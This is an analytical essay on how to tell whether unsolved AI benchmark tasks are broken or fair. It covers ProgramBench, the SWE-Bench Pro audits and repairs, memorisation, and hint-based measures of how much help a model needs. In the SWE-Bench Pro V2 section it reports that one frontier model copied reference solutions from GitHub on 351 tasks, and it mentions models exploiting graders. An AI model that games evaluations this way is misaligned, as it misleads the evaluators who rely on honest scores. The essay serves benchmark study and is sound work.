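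If the post is right, the audit missed at least one case. Yang and colleagues agree with the post that functionality absent from every observable source would be close to impossible to discover, and that testing it would penalise models for missing something they couldn't see. They disagree only about whether this happens, which anyone could check by comparing the seqtk tests with seqtk's documentation and help text. But one faulty task doesn't show that the other 199 are impossible, so the post's title goes further than its evidence.

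Such a fault could arise partly because the agent that wrote the tests could read the source code and kept adding tests to reach lines that the existing ones had not run. The code behind an undocumented subcommand runs only when a test calls the subcommand by name, so this process led the agent towards the behaviour that an outsider was least likely to find.

An agent could still discover both names by trying every possibility, if the program responded differently to real and invented names. There are about 12.4 million strings of up to five lowercase letters, so trying them all at 1,000 attempts a second would take about 3.4 hours, and the time limit is six hours. But guessing millions of names is not a reasonable way to learn a requirement, and it would be odd to reward it. Yang and colleagues themselves object to tests that encourage agents to feed a program random inputs.

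A reader commenting on *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* raised a different concern. In one task, 79 tests, about 10% of the total, were labeled as failed by the reference program, which the reader took as a sign that something was wrong with the benchmark. The researchers discarded these tests, so they can't lower an agent's score. But they do suggest that the agent writing the tests often misjudged the program or wrote tests that did not run reliably, which is a reason to look closely at the remaining tests.

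### What a hint about seqtk would show

Suppose a designer changed the seqtk task only by adding a sentence that named the two subcommands. A guided agent could run them, copy their behaviour and pass every test. This would prove that the task is solvable but not show whether the original was fair, since the agent might have succeeded only because of the added sentence.

The solve rate cannot show whether a hint supplies missing information or points to information the agent already has. The seqtk hint might raise the solve rate as sharply as stating the rule did in Hong and colleagues' visual puzzles. But the puzzle drawings already contained the evidence for the rule, while nothing the agent receives for seqtk contains the names, if the critics are right. A designer has to compare the hint with the original materials to see this difference, and one who skips the comparison will overestimate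 how likely the task is to be sound.

To help find the cause of the failures, the designer could regrade the existing unguided submissions without the tests for the two subcommands, which requires no new runs. If a submission then passed every remaining test, the missing names alone had caused it to fail. If it still failed, the agent had other problems as well.

The designer could also try a weaker hint, telling the agent that the program has subcommands its help text does not list, without naming them. If agents then found the names, this would show that the search is feasible when solvers know to look, but the original task would still include no reason to look.

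*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* proposes giving agents feedback from the tests, either the number of failed tests or the error messages. This would reveal missing requirements, but an agent that sees a test's expected output can write a program that returns the right answer for that test and is wrong elsewhere. The benchmark designer would need a separate set of hidden tests to catch this.

### Failures the agents could have avoided

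Missing information can't explain most of the zeros on ProgramBench. In 98.1% of runs, the agent submitted its solution before reaching a time or step limit. GPT 5.4 typically ran only 17 commands per task. Many agents therefore stopped long before exploring the program thoroughly.

In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether better exploration would help. One agent first investigated the program and wrote a detailed description of its behaviour, and a second agent used it to build the new version. This raised the test pass rate by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models. The description resembles a hint, but the first agent wrote it from the original materials, so the information in it must have been available all along. Some of the gain may have come from extra work, because the first agent had its own allowance of 1,000 steps and six hours.

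One of their examples shows an agent losing information it already had. In a task based on gomplate, a program that fills in text templates, GPT-5.5 obtained a full list of the function groups on its fourth step. It never mentioned six of the groups again and left them out of its program, which made 126 tests fail. A hint that repeated the list would have reminded the agent of those groups without giving it new information.

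### The first solve and the authors' reply

The first solve came about a week after release. Lieret (2026) reported that GPT 5.5 had solved a task at two levels of reasoning effort, writing one program in C and the other in Python. In an interview for Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), Yang identified the task as cmatrix, which displays an animation in the terminal, and called it one of the easiest in the benchmark.

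This is better evidence than a reference run, because the grader accepted two new programs in different languages. It disproves the claim that the whole benchmark is impossible. But solving cmatrix does not show that any other task is solvable. The tests for seqtk, for example, could still require undocumented subcommands. Chen and colleagues later reported that even the strongest models fully solve fewer than 1% of tasks.

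In the interview, Yang also responded to the general charge that the benchmark was impossible. He said people had made similar comments about SWE-bench, his earlier benchmark of real software problems, and that he found such scepticism helpful. Models later solved most of SWE-bench, so early disbelief is a poor guide to what is possible. But Yang's reply does not address the specific complaint about seqtk. SWE-bench's history also gives the critics some support, because OpenAI later found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had screened for faulty tasks.

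### Human solvers as proof of possibility

Another reader of the post asked how people would do on ProgramBench. If people also scored zero, a model's zero would mean little. Designers have often used human solvers to show that a task can be done without hints.

A commenter in the same discussion argued that this approach will not scale, because as agents take on longer tasks, a human check requires someone to work for just as long. The commenter suggested instead testing people who use the latest AI models. Yang made a related point to Snorkel AI, saying that he could not rebuild FFmpeg in a month but a model might.

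The median program in ProgramBench has 8,635 lines of code, 22 contributors and a history of almost eight years. The existence of these programs proves that people could write them, but those people were free to decide how the programs should behave. Anyone rebuilding one has to discover all those decisions from the outside.

A human failure is also hard to interpret, because a skilled person, like a model, can fail a fair task. MirrorCode's designers chose programs for their similar benchmark that seemed feasible for a human engineer to rebuild. An engineer who had attempted some of the tasks wrote in the discussion that they did not think they had ever got a perfect score. Small quirks and bugs in the original programs were hard to reproduce exactly.

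People assisted by AI could show at a lower cost that a task can be solved, as long as they have no more information than the agent. Someone who already knows seqtk, or who looks it up online, has the missing names, so their success would have the same weakness as success with a hint.

Checking whether a task is fair also takes much less work than solving it. A reviewer could ask, for each hidden test, how a solver would find the command that the test uses. That requires no programming, and the reviewer would have noticed the problem with seqtk at the first test of an undocumented subcommand. A complete solve still helps show that someone can combine all the pieces.

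### What SWE-Bench Pro added to the issue texts

The problem of missing information arose differently in SWE-Bench Pro. Its tasks come from the history of real software projects, where someone reports an issue and a developer writes a change to resolve it. The agent has to write its own version of the change, and the project's tests determine whether it works.

The people who wrote these issue reports could discuss the details with the developers later, so the reports did not need to be complete, as exam questions do. The developers wrote tests for one particular change, so a test may call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the report. An agent that chose a different name would fail, however good its code was.

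Dan and colleagues describe how SWE-Bench Pro adds human-written requirements to each issue, and an interface that lists the new functions and how to call them. These additions can give the agent enough information to satisfy the tests without guessing. But they are difficult to get right, because too little detail makes correct solutions fail and too much gives away the solution. Dan and colleagues later found both faults in the benchmark.

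### OpenAI's audit

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It described the older SWE-bench Verified as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen its problems during training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

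An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task inside its software project, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task. That review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

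The agents' access to the projects was important for judging fairness, because an instruction can look incomplete on its own when the nearby code shows what to do. The investigation was meant to separate these cases from requirements that a solver could not reasonably infer. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true number of faults could be higher.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories:

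- Overly strict tests require a particular implementation that the instruction does not mention.
- Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- Misleading instructions point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete solutions can pass.

The first three can make a correct solution fail, while the last makes a task too easy, so models can still pass some broken tasks. By July, the best reported pass rate on the benchmark was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, the best model must have passed at least 105 of them. Low coverage was the engineers' most common choice of fault for only about 69 tasks, so the model passed at least 36 broken tasks with a different main fault.

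The reviewing engineers judged some tasks unfair even though a strong model had passed them. In some of these tasks, the model may have guessed what the tests checked for or already known the original code. The engineers may also have been too strict about others.

### Repairs to instructions and graders

In SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They counted each task once, under its main fault.

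| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The grader or environment decides the score regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction gives away details of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
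| Other | 15 | 6 |

Together, the repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice the share OpenAI estimates is broken, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific changes were to grading files, and many of these changes just stopped the grader from running tests unrelated to the task.

The changes to instructions were mostly short and added an exact value, a piece of text, an order or the form of a function that the tests already required. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks where the fault was in the tests, because rewriting tests to fit an instruction would change what the benchmark measures. In one discarded task, the instruction described a function that takes one type of object, but the test gave it another.

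Repairs to the grader worked differently, by allowing it to accept the same patch it had previously rejected. In one task, from a project called flipt, the agent has to change how the software handles certain settings. A correct solution also updates a file of example settings. The hidden tests came with their own changes to that file, and the old grader could not apply them after the agent had edited it. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs across the benchmark to this fault before the repair and none after it.

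A guided variant would have revealed the fault in the flipt task but hidden the one in the vuls task. In the flipt task, an agent with a perfect plan would still have edited the example file and failed, so the designer would have suspected the grader. In the vuls task, the test expected "Sample" instead of "Sample.app", and a hint could have stated the missing rule. The agent would then have passed, and the designer might have concluded that nothing was wrong.

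Both kinds of repair raised scores. In the group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions that included vuls, every earlier configuration had failed the same 18, and every frontier system now solves 15. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the V2 tasks, compared with the earlier best of 80.3%, but the effect of the repairs on the whole benchmark is harder to isolate because the models also improved and the 89 discarded tasks no longer count.

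Stricter rules on cheating had the opposite effect. During the repairs, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it had solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. V2 blocks all network access except to the model itself and grades each solution in a fresh copy of the environment.

### When a hint should become a repair

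A hint and a repair can both be a sentence added to the instruction, and both can turn failure into success. A hint makes a fair task easier by telling the solver something it was supposed to work out, so the designer removes it after the guided run. A repair has to stay, because it makes an unfair task fair by stating something the solver could not have found out.

The same type of information can be a hint in one task and a repair in another. In a debugging task, the name of the faulty function is a hint, because the solver can find it by investigating the code. If a hidden test calls a new function by a fixed name, that name is a repair, because the solver can't learn it from the existing code.

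The engineers who worked on V2 applied this distinction through a rule. If a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference solution adds, the instruction must state the behaviour but not how the reference solution implements it. They discarded a task if the only way to pass a test was to copy the reference solution's implementation, because stating that requirement would have given the answer away.

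After a successful guided run, a designer can apply a similar rule by checking that each fact in the hint can be traced to the instruction, the files or something the solver could reasonably discover. Any fact that can't be traced should be added to the task permanently. The designer should then run the repaired task without the rest of the hint, because only that solve rate measures how well agents do on a fair version.

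Adding the two subcommand names to the documentation could be enough to fix the seqtk task. Agents would still have to run the subcommands and work out what they do, so the task would keep most of its difficulty. Dropping the tests for these subcommands would also make the task fair, but the benchmark would no longer cover that part of the program.

### Solves from memory

At least one system solves each of the 642 tasks in V2. Dan and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable, and given the stricter grading, it is good evidence. It does not show that every task is fair, because a model may know the answer from its training data. The projects and their original fixes are public and older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking internet access does not stop a model from remembering them.

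A model that remembers the original code can satisfy a requirement that the instruction never states, such as removing ".app" from a folder name. Its solution passes the grader and shows that the task can be done, but an equally able solver without that memory would fail. Several models solving the same task adds little reassurance that the instruction is complete, because they may all have learned from the same public code.

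Memory doesn't always help, since no system solved the original vuls task even though the fix was public. For ProgramBench, Yang and colleagues tried to limit the benefit of memory by making models write in a different language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for each of the three GPT models and hardly changed for the others. These results don't settle how much the models relied on memory, because the switch can also move a model to a language it handles better.

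An agent that recognises seqtk might also remember the undocumented subcommands. The rules tell it to rely only on what it observes, but grading the finished program can't reveal where the knowledge came from. The record of the run might, because finding a subcommand by experiment produces failed attempts. An agent that types an undocumented name correctly the first time probably knew it already.

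Dan and colleagues' blind check of edited instructions is much better protected against this problem, because the second engineer had not seen the reference solution. They point out that *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark, instead checked its changes with trial runs by models, which could have memorized the answers.

The blind check covered only tasks with edited instructions, about 167 of the 642 by the counts in V2. For the remaining 475 or so, the evidence of fairness comes from the audits and from solves by models that may have seen the code before. Asking engineers to attempt a random sample of those tasks from the instructions alone would show how many requirements the audits had missed.

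## Measuring how much help a model needs

Most of the guided runs described so far used one or two fixed hints, such as OpenAI's plan and partial code or the written hints in the research coding benchmarks. If a model fails with a plan and succeeds with partial code, it needed more help than the plan but no more than the partial code. Several groups have tried to quantify the help a model needs more precisely. They were studying models and generally assumed the tasks were sound, but their methods can also help a designer who suspects a task is broken.

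*Hinted Scaling Laws*, a paper from Stanford University, tries to forecast how well a large model will do before anyone pays to train it. The usual method is to train a series of small models, plot their scores against their size and extend the trend. On a hard benchmark, the small models all score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. The paper therefore makes the benchmark easier by adjustable amounts, so that even small models solve some of it.

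### The hint level as a number

The researchers call the amount of help a model gets H. At H = 0, the model takes the original benchmark. As H rises, the problems and the grading stay the same. The researchers tried three methods of giving help.

**Truncation** puts the beginning of a correct solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the prompt includes the first 30% of the solution, cut off at the end of a word, and the model then writes its own answer.

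**Masking** replaces randomly chosen words in the solution with blank markers, one per word, so the solution keeps its full length. At H = 0.3, 30% of the words stay visible.

**Logit mixing** gives a second, stronger model a say in every word. A language model writes by giving each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turning the scores into probabilities. Logit mixing adds the scores of the stronger model, the teacher:

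mixed score = model's score + H × teacher's score

The program draws a token using the mixed scores, adds it to the text that both models see, and repeats. At H = 0, the evaluated model writes alone. As H grows, the teacher's preferences dominate. H has no upper limit, but the researchers tested values up to 16. In the main experiment, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a correct solution in its prompt.

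Truncation and masking produce guided variants, whereas logit mixing changes the solver by having the teacher write part of the answer. Success with logit mixing at high H is therefore weak evidence of what the evaluated model could do with a hint.

### Why the solution must not contain the answer

The experiments used three sets of questions with short answers: GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (an American mathematics competition) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (expert-level questions from many fields). GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For the other two, the researchers had leading models write solutions until there were ten correct ones per problem. A model then rewrote each solution to end before the last step without stating the answer.

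Without this step, masking would mostly measure how often the model saw the answer. If the answer is a single number, showing 30% of the words reveals it about 30% of the time. The researchers searched the rewritten solutions for the answer and found it in 19 of the 600 AIME solutions and 158 of the 1,760 HLE solutions, mostly by coincidence, for example as an intermediate value. Only four of the AIME solutions and two of the HLE solutions gave the answer away.

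They also tested what happens when the hint is nothing but the answer. In this control, the program submits the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try:

hinted accuracy = H + (1 − H) × unhinted accuracy

Every model that scores zero unaided then has a hinted accuracy of exactly H. A model that can almost solve the problems gets the same curve as one with no relevant ability, so the hinted scores can't improve a forecast.

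The control also shows that a rising solve rate is useful evidence that a task isn't broken only if the solver has to work out the answer. Suppose the answer key to a mathematics problem is wrong. A program that submits the key's answer with probability H will have a solve rate that rises steadily to 100% as H increases, even though the grader would reject every correct solution.

### One formula for size and help

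The researchers tested Delphi, a series of models trained for studies of this kind, and four families of released models, three Qwen and one Gemma. Accuracy rose smoothly with H in all of them. The rise was steady with masking, but with truncation accuracy hardly changed until the model had been given most of the solution.

Larger models also did better at each hint level. The researchers combined the two effects in one formula:

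accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

- C is the size of the model, measured as the base-10 logarithm of either its number of parameters or the computation used to train it.
- H is the hint level.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
- A is the ceiling, which can be below 100%.
- L is the bottom of the S-shaped curve, and F is a floor below which accuracy can't fall. Together they allow accuracy to stay flat among the smallest models before it starts to rise.
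- β₁ and β₂ set how strongly accuracy responds to size and to help, and β₃ shifts the whole curve.

The formula adds size and help inside σ, so it treats one as a substitute for the other. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 4, raising H by 0.5 adds 2 to the sum. Raising C by 1, which means using ten times as much training computation, also adds 2. A small model with half a unit of help should therefore score the same as an unaided model trained with ten times the computation.

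To make a forecast, the researchers fit the six constants to the scores of small models at every hint level. They then put in the large model's C and set H to 0, which removes the help term and gives the predicted score on the original benchmark. The hinted runs show how quickly accuracy grows with size, which the small models' unhinted scores can't show because they are all near zero.

### How well the forecasts worked

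The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. The researchers forecast that score to within 3 percentage points using logit mixing and models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. A standard forecast from the same models' unhinted scores was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models trained with up to a tenth of the computation.

Across Delphi and the released families, the hinted forecasts, which averaged the predictions from masking and truncation, had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard forecasts. They were more accurate in 17 of 19 comparisons. The standard method was sometimes a very weak baseline. Using only the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted close to 100% on AIME for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

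Some of the accuracy depends on favourable conditions. When the researchers forecast Delphi scores more than tenfold beyond the models they had fitted, masking alone predicted scores that were too low and truncation alone predicted scores that were too high, so averaging the two offset some of the error. Logit mixing had an average error of 3.3 points when most Delphi sizes had three separately trained models, but 10.2 points with only the models in the original series.

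Hints also helped to rank weak models. The experiment covered seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE. Their true order was established with at least 1,024 unhinted attempts per problem. The goal was to recover that order from one attempt per problem, using truncation at a mixture of hint levels. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. It was 0.33 higher with hints than without on AIME, and 0.27 higher on HLE. Without hints, it took five or six attempts per problem to do as well.

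### When the same hint level is not the same help

H = 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every model. In the ranking experiment, masking was no better than a single unhinted attempt on AIME, because some model families gained more from it than others and their curves crossed. Sol and Opus also gained different amounts from the same page of advice in Memphis.

Logit mixing in effect gave larger models less help. At intermediate hint levels on AIME, the smaller Qwen2.5 models scored higher than the larger ones. The smaller models' next-token predictions were less confident, so the teacher's scores overrode them more often. At H = 1, when the teacher and the model disagreed about the best next token, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% with one 14 times its size. Rescaling the teacher's scores to match each model's own largely corrected this, but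 the researchers chose the correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

Some models can barely use hints. Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored at most 12% on GSM8K under truncation, even when given the entire worked solution except the answer. Much stronger models solve GSM8K's school problems easily, so these failures reflect weak models rather than broken problems. The same is true of the older models that failed Online Retailer even with OpenAI's partial code.

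### What the method needs

Truncation and masking require a correct solution to every problem, which is hardest to get for the problems most in doubt. The researchers used 176 of the 2,500 HLE questions. They removed questions with images, multiple-choice questions and others that offered a set of possible answers. They also removed any question for which they could not generate a correct solution. Some of those must be too hard for current models, and others may have a wrong answer in the key, but the filter doesn't distinguish between them.

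The grader had therefore accepted a leading model's solution to every AIME and HLE problem in the experiment, and the problems were all-fail tasks only for the small models. For a task that no model has solved, the designer would have to cut up the task author's reference solution, which may contain private knowledge.

The main forecasting results also exclude any family in which every model scored 0 without hints, since the forecast would be trivial, and any in which every model scored above 0. The first exclusion leaves out the case of a designer with a benchmark that every model fails. An appendix covers two nearly flat cases, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 on HLE. Their unhinted scores stay between about 2% and 4% at every model size, but accuracy still rises smoothly with H.

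All three benchmarks consist of questions with short answers, so they lack the environments that might crash and the hidden tests of a program's behaviour that caused many of the faults in agentic tasks. The researchers suggest that a hint for an agent could replay part of a successful run and let the agent finish from there, but they did not try this.

### Counting help in bits

Help can also be measured by how much information it contains. A problem with repeated attempts motivated this work. Even a small chance of success may matter for dangerous abilities, but if a model's chance is far below one in n, then n attempts will almost always produce no successes. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, that result can't distinguish a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

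Google DeepMind tried to estimate such chances in its 2024 evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Each time the agent acts, it first produces several possible next steps, and a program sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number i, the help counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

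Suppose that a task takes three steps and that the expert picks the first, third and second options.

| Step | Option picked | Cost in bits | Implied chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | log₂(1 × 2) = 1.00 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3rd | log₂(3 × 4) = 3.58 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 2nd | log₂(2 × 3) = 2.58 | 1/6 |
| Whole task | | 7.17 | 1/144 |

The expert has supplied about 7.2 bits, so the method puts the agent's chance of finishing alone at 1 in 144, or 0.7%. The implied probabilities for options 1, 2, 3 and so on (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …) add up to 1 if the list is endless, so they form a valid probability distribution. But they depend only on an option's place in the list, not on how likely the agent was to take a useful step.

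Højmark and colleagues identify the main flaw as the method never putting the chance of getting a step right above 1/2, even when almost every option would make progress and the chance should be close to 1. An agent with a 99% chance of getting each of ten steps right would finish about 90% of the time, but the method would put its chance of finishing at no more than 1 in 1,024.

The researchers tested the method on ten multi-step tasks, mostly from the GAIA benchmark, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo as the agents. The estimates were consistently too low and correlated only weakly with the real solve rates, so they called the method unreliable for safety decisions.

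They measured the real solve rates with 100 attempts per task, so their test could not cover the very small chances of success that DeepMind designed the method for. But the flaw in the formula applies at any solve rate, and it grows with the number of easy steps.

DeepMind also had a method that needed less human help. It split a task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates to estimate how often the agent would solve the whole task. When Højmark and colleagues required agents to complete every milestone in order, the estimates were good for nine of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, as most benchmarks do, the real solve rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval for seven of the ten. The estimates were too low because agents often reached the answer by skipping or reordering milestones.

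### Letting the model set the price

The method Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) use in *Priced Guidance* avoids this flaw, though they were not responding to the critique. They wanted to know how likely a model is to come up with the idea of a research paper it has never seen. The model asks multiple-choice questions and assigns each possible answer a probability in advance. A second model, the guide, knows the paper and picks the right answers. An answer to which the model gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so an answer it was already sure of adds almost nothing.

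In the paper's example, the target is ResNet, a design for image recognition. The model's first question is about the field of research, and it gives computer vision a probability of 0.30. The guide picks computer vision, which counts as 1.74 bits of help. After three answers totaling 7.38 bits, the model proposes the right idea.

Wen and colleagues prove that if a model needs K bits of guidance on average, its chance of success without guidance is at least

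2⁻ᴷ

The reasoning is short. In an unguided run, the model draws its own answers at random using the probabilities it stated. Its chance of drawing exactly the answers the guide would have picked is the product of those probabilities, which is 2⁻ᴷ for that run. Other answers might also lead to the idea, so the true chance can be higher but not lower. For the ResNet illustration, the minimum is about 1 in 167. (K also includes a charge when the judge accepts the final idea only some of the time.)

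This method guarantees a minimum chance of success without guidance, whereas DeepMind's method estimated that chance. On 87 recent papers, the best model, Fable 5.1, needed a median of 69.9 bits of help, which guarantees a chance of only about 10⁻²¹. But the measure still separates models that would all score zero in any practical number of unguided attempts. GLM 5.3 needed a median of 102.4 bits.

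Even with guidance, none of the five models produced an idea close enough to one paper, the report on the Kimi K3 model, to pass the more lenient of two judges. Wen and colleagues think this is because the report combines many new techniques, so describing it would take far more guidance than usual. That is plausible, but the comparison may also suit such a report badly, because the judge looks for one central idea. The runs also had spending limits.

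### Counting hints in education

In the 1980s, the educational psychologists Joseph Campione and Ann Brown measured how readily children learned by counting the hints they needed. In these graduated-prompt studies, they gave a child who was stuck on a problem a general hint, then more explicit ones until the child could solve it. An ordinary test measures only what children can do alone, so two children who fail it get the same score, even though one may need only a hint and the other a full explanation.

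A tester can learn about the child from the hint count only if the problem itself is sound. The same is true of H and bits. A designer with an all-fail task wants instead to learn about the problem from the solver, and so needs a solver known to use hints well, which rules out the small Delphi models.

### What a rising curve shows about the problems

If accuracy rises smoothly with H, most of the problems in the set are probably not broken. The rise means that models given more of a correct solution, without its answer, completed the rest more often, and that the grader accepted their results. If the grader had rejected every correct answer, accuracy would have stayed flat.

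The published curves are averages over all the problems in a benchmark, so a few broken ones can go unnoticed. If 3 of the 60 AIME problems had wrong answers in the key and a model given the most help solved all the others, its curve would level off at 95%. The formula would fit that curve perfectly with its ceiling, A, set to 0.95. A single broken problem would lower the ceiling by 1.7 points on AIME and by 0.6 points on the HLE set. Both drops are smaller than the fitted formula's average error, which was about 3 points for masking and truncation.

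The ceiling can also be low when no problem is broken, because some models can't finish a solution even when given most of it. The value of A therefore doesn't show whether any problem is broken.

To find broken problems, a designer would have to plot a separate curve for each problem. For AIME and HLE, the researchers made ten attempts per problem at each hint level, so a family of six models provides 600 hinted attempts per problem for each method. If a problem's success rate stays at zero at every hint level while strong models solve other problems with moderate help, someone should check its answer and its grader.

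Results for single problems are noisier than averages. When Wen and colleagues ran Opus 5 twice on the same 40 papers, the median help needed was 45.0 bits in one run and 46.4 in the other, but the amounts for individual papers were only moderately correlated between runs. A designer should therefore repeat the attempts before acting on one odd curve.

Truncation could also help designers judge whether a problem is fair, because it reveals the solution in order. If the solve rate jumps when a particular sentence is added, that sentence probably contains what the solver was missing, and the designer can check whether that fact can be derived from the original problem.

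## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a guided solve rate shows

The table lists the main cases and their results with and without help. Nobody ran guided attempts in two of them, and in SWE-Bench Pro the help became a permanent part of the instruction.

| Case | Help | Who wrote it | Without help | With help | What the comparison supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTrans | Feedback from running the code | Nobody: the test runs produced it | 12 of 108 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 53 of 108 | At least 30 all-fail tasks are solvable |
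| Visual Cipher Bench, three rule-discovery puzzles | The rule | The researchers | 0 of 27 attempts | 23 of 27 | All three are solvable, and finding the rule is the hard part |
| Memphis, by Ahmed and Khalil | One page of advice | The researchers | 1.0 lamps (Sol), 2.2 (Opus) | 9.2 (Sol), 4.6 (Opus) | The simulated task can be done, and the gain depends on the model |
| OpenAI's Online Retailer | A plan, or partial code | OpenAI | No solves | None with the plan; o3 and o4-mini solved it with code | The network can be attacked, and the exploit is the obstacle |
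| Cybench | Questions leading to the flag | The researchers | 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 17.5% | Little, because the step budget changed too |
| NanoGPT speedrunning | Pseudocode, description, mini-paper | DeepSeek-R1, corrected by hand | At most 20% of the speedup | Up to 46% | Agents struggle to implement changes they have been told about |
| RExBench | Locations, or step-by-step instructions | The researchers | 33% (best agent) | 43% | Two all-fail tasks are solvable, and two remain in doubt |
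| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | Part of a correct solution, without the answer | Mostly language models | Near zero for small models | Rises smoothly with the amount shown | Most problems in each set work |
| Terminal-Bench audit, by Lue Chee Lip and colleagues | None | | 125 tasks unsolved | Not run | The author's solution passed on 85 of them, and 78 also cleared the other checks |
| ProgramBench | None | | 0 of 200 tasks at release | Not run | The original programs pass, but critics dispute the fairness of at least one task |
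| SWE-Bench Pro, 27 tasks with repaired instructions | Missing requirements | Engineers | 18 tasks unsolved | Every frontier system solves 15 | The original instructions were unfair |

The hints can't be ranked by strength from these results, because an average number of lamps, a fraction of a speedup and a share of solved tasks have no common scale.

In nearly every case with hints, the people or models that wrote them already had a correct solution, so a designer who can write a good hint can usually also do a reference run. ROSTrans needed no hint writer because the feedback came from running each model's own code.

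The experiments also differed in purpose. Ahmed and Khalil, like the RExBench researchers, wanted to confirm that their tasks were possible, while most of the others wanted to measure models. An average solve rate is useful for measuring models, but it can't confirm that a particular task is possible. RExBench's average rose from 33% to 43%, but its results for individual tasks were needed to show which all-fail tasks were solvable.

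### Four patterns for one model and one task

If a model fails a task unaided and then solves it honestly with a hint, the task is solvable, but the reason for the unguided failures is still uncertain. The model may have missed an idea that it could have found, the hint may have stated an undisclosed requirement, or the difference may be luck. An agent with a 10% chance of success on every attempt, with or without the hint, has a 24% chance of failing five unguided attempts and then succeeding on at least one of five guided ones. Such luck weakens the claim that the hint helped, but not the claim that the task is solvable.

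The most explanations remain possible when a model fails both with and without a hint. The task may be too hard even with help, or it may be broken. The hint may have left out what the model needed, or the model may not have used the hint. OpenAI's older models, for example, did not always read the code they had received. Another model's result can rule out some of these explanations, as Sol's did on the Memphis seed where Opus delivered no lamps.

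If a model succeeds both with and without the hint, it probably didn't need the hint. But a grader that accepts too much would produce the same pattern, so an empty submission is a useful control. The measure may also be too coarse to show the hint's effect. In D2K-Bench, guidance made programs faster, but the leading models' programs were correct with or without it.

If a model solves a task unaided but fails it with a hint, the task is solvable, and the failure points to chance or to the hint. This happened with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on RExBench's Othello task. If someone's hints lower scores on tasks that models can already solve, failures with that person's hints on tasks that every model fails unaided deserve less weight as evidence that those tasks are broken.

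### How much one result should change the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a guided run changes the probability that a task is broken. The rates in this example are invented because nobody has measured them.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 unsolved tasks and 30% are broken, either because no correct solution can pass or because the grader enforces an undisclosed requirement. With guidance, a model solves 70% of the sound tasks. It also passes 5% of the broken ones, for example by exploiting the grader or guessing a requirement.

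| Guided result | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Chance that the task is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 15 | 490 | 3% |
| Failed | 285 | 210 | 58% |

A guided solve cuts the chance that a task is broken from 30% to about 3%, while a guided failure raises it to about 58%, which is still close to even odds. The solve is stronger evidence because it is 14 times as likely on a sound task as on a broken one (70% against 5%), whereas a failure is only about three times as likely on a broken task as on a sound one (95% against 30%).

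Now suppose the hints supply undisclosed requirements, so the model passes 50% of the broken tasks. The solved group then contains 150 broken tasks and 490 sound ones, so a solved task has a 23% chance of being broken. A 50% pass rate is plausible for hints written from the reference solution, because they can include a rule that the instruction omits. Such mismatches between instruction and grader were the most common defect Buchanan and colleagues found in Terminal-Bench 2.0.

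The assumed 30% share of broken tasks is within the range that the Terminal-Bench audit suggests. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues found a broken reference, dominant infrastructure failures or an exploitable grader in 26 of their 125 all-fail tasks, or 21%. Adding the 21 tasks with uncertified solvability gives 38%. With the original solve rates, the chance that a task is broken after a guided solve would be 2% if the share is 21%, and 4% if it is 38%. After a guided failure, the chance would be 45% or 66%. The audit did not test whether the remaining tasks were fair, so the true share could be higher than 38%.

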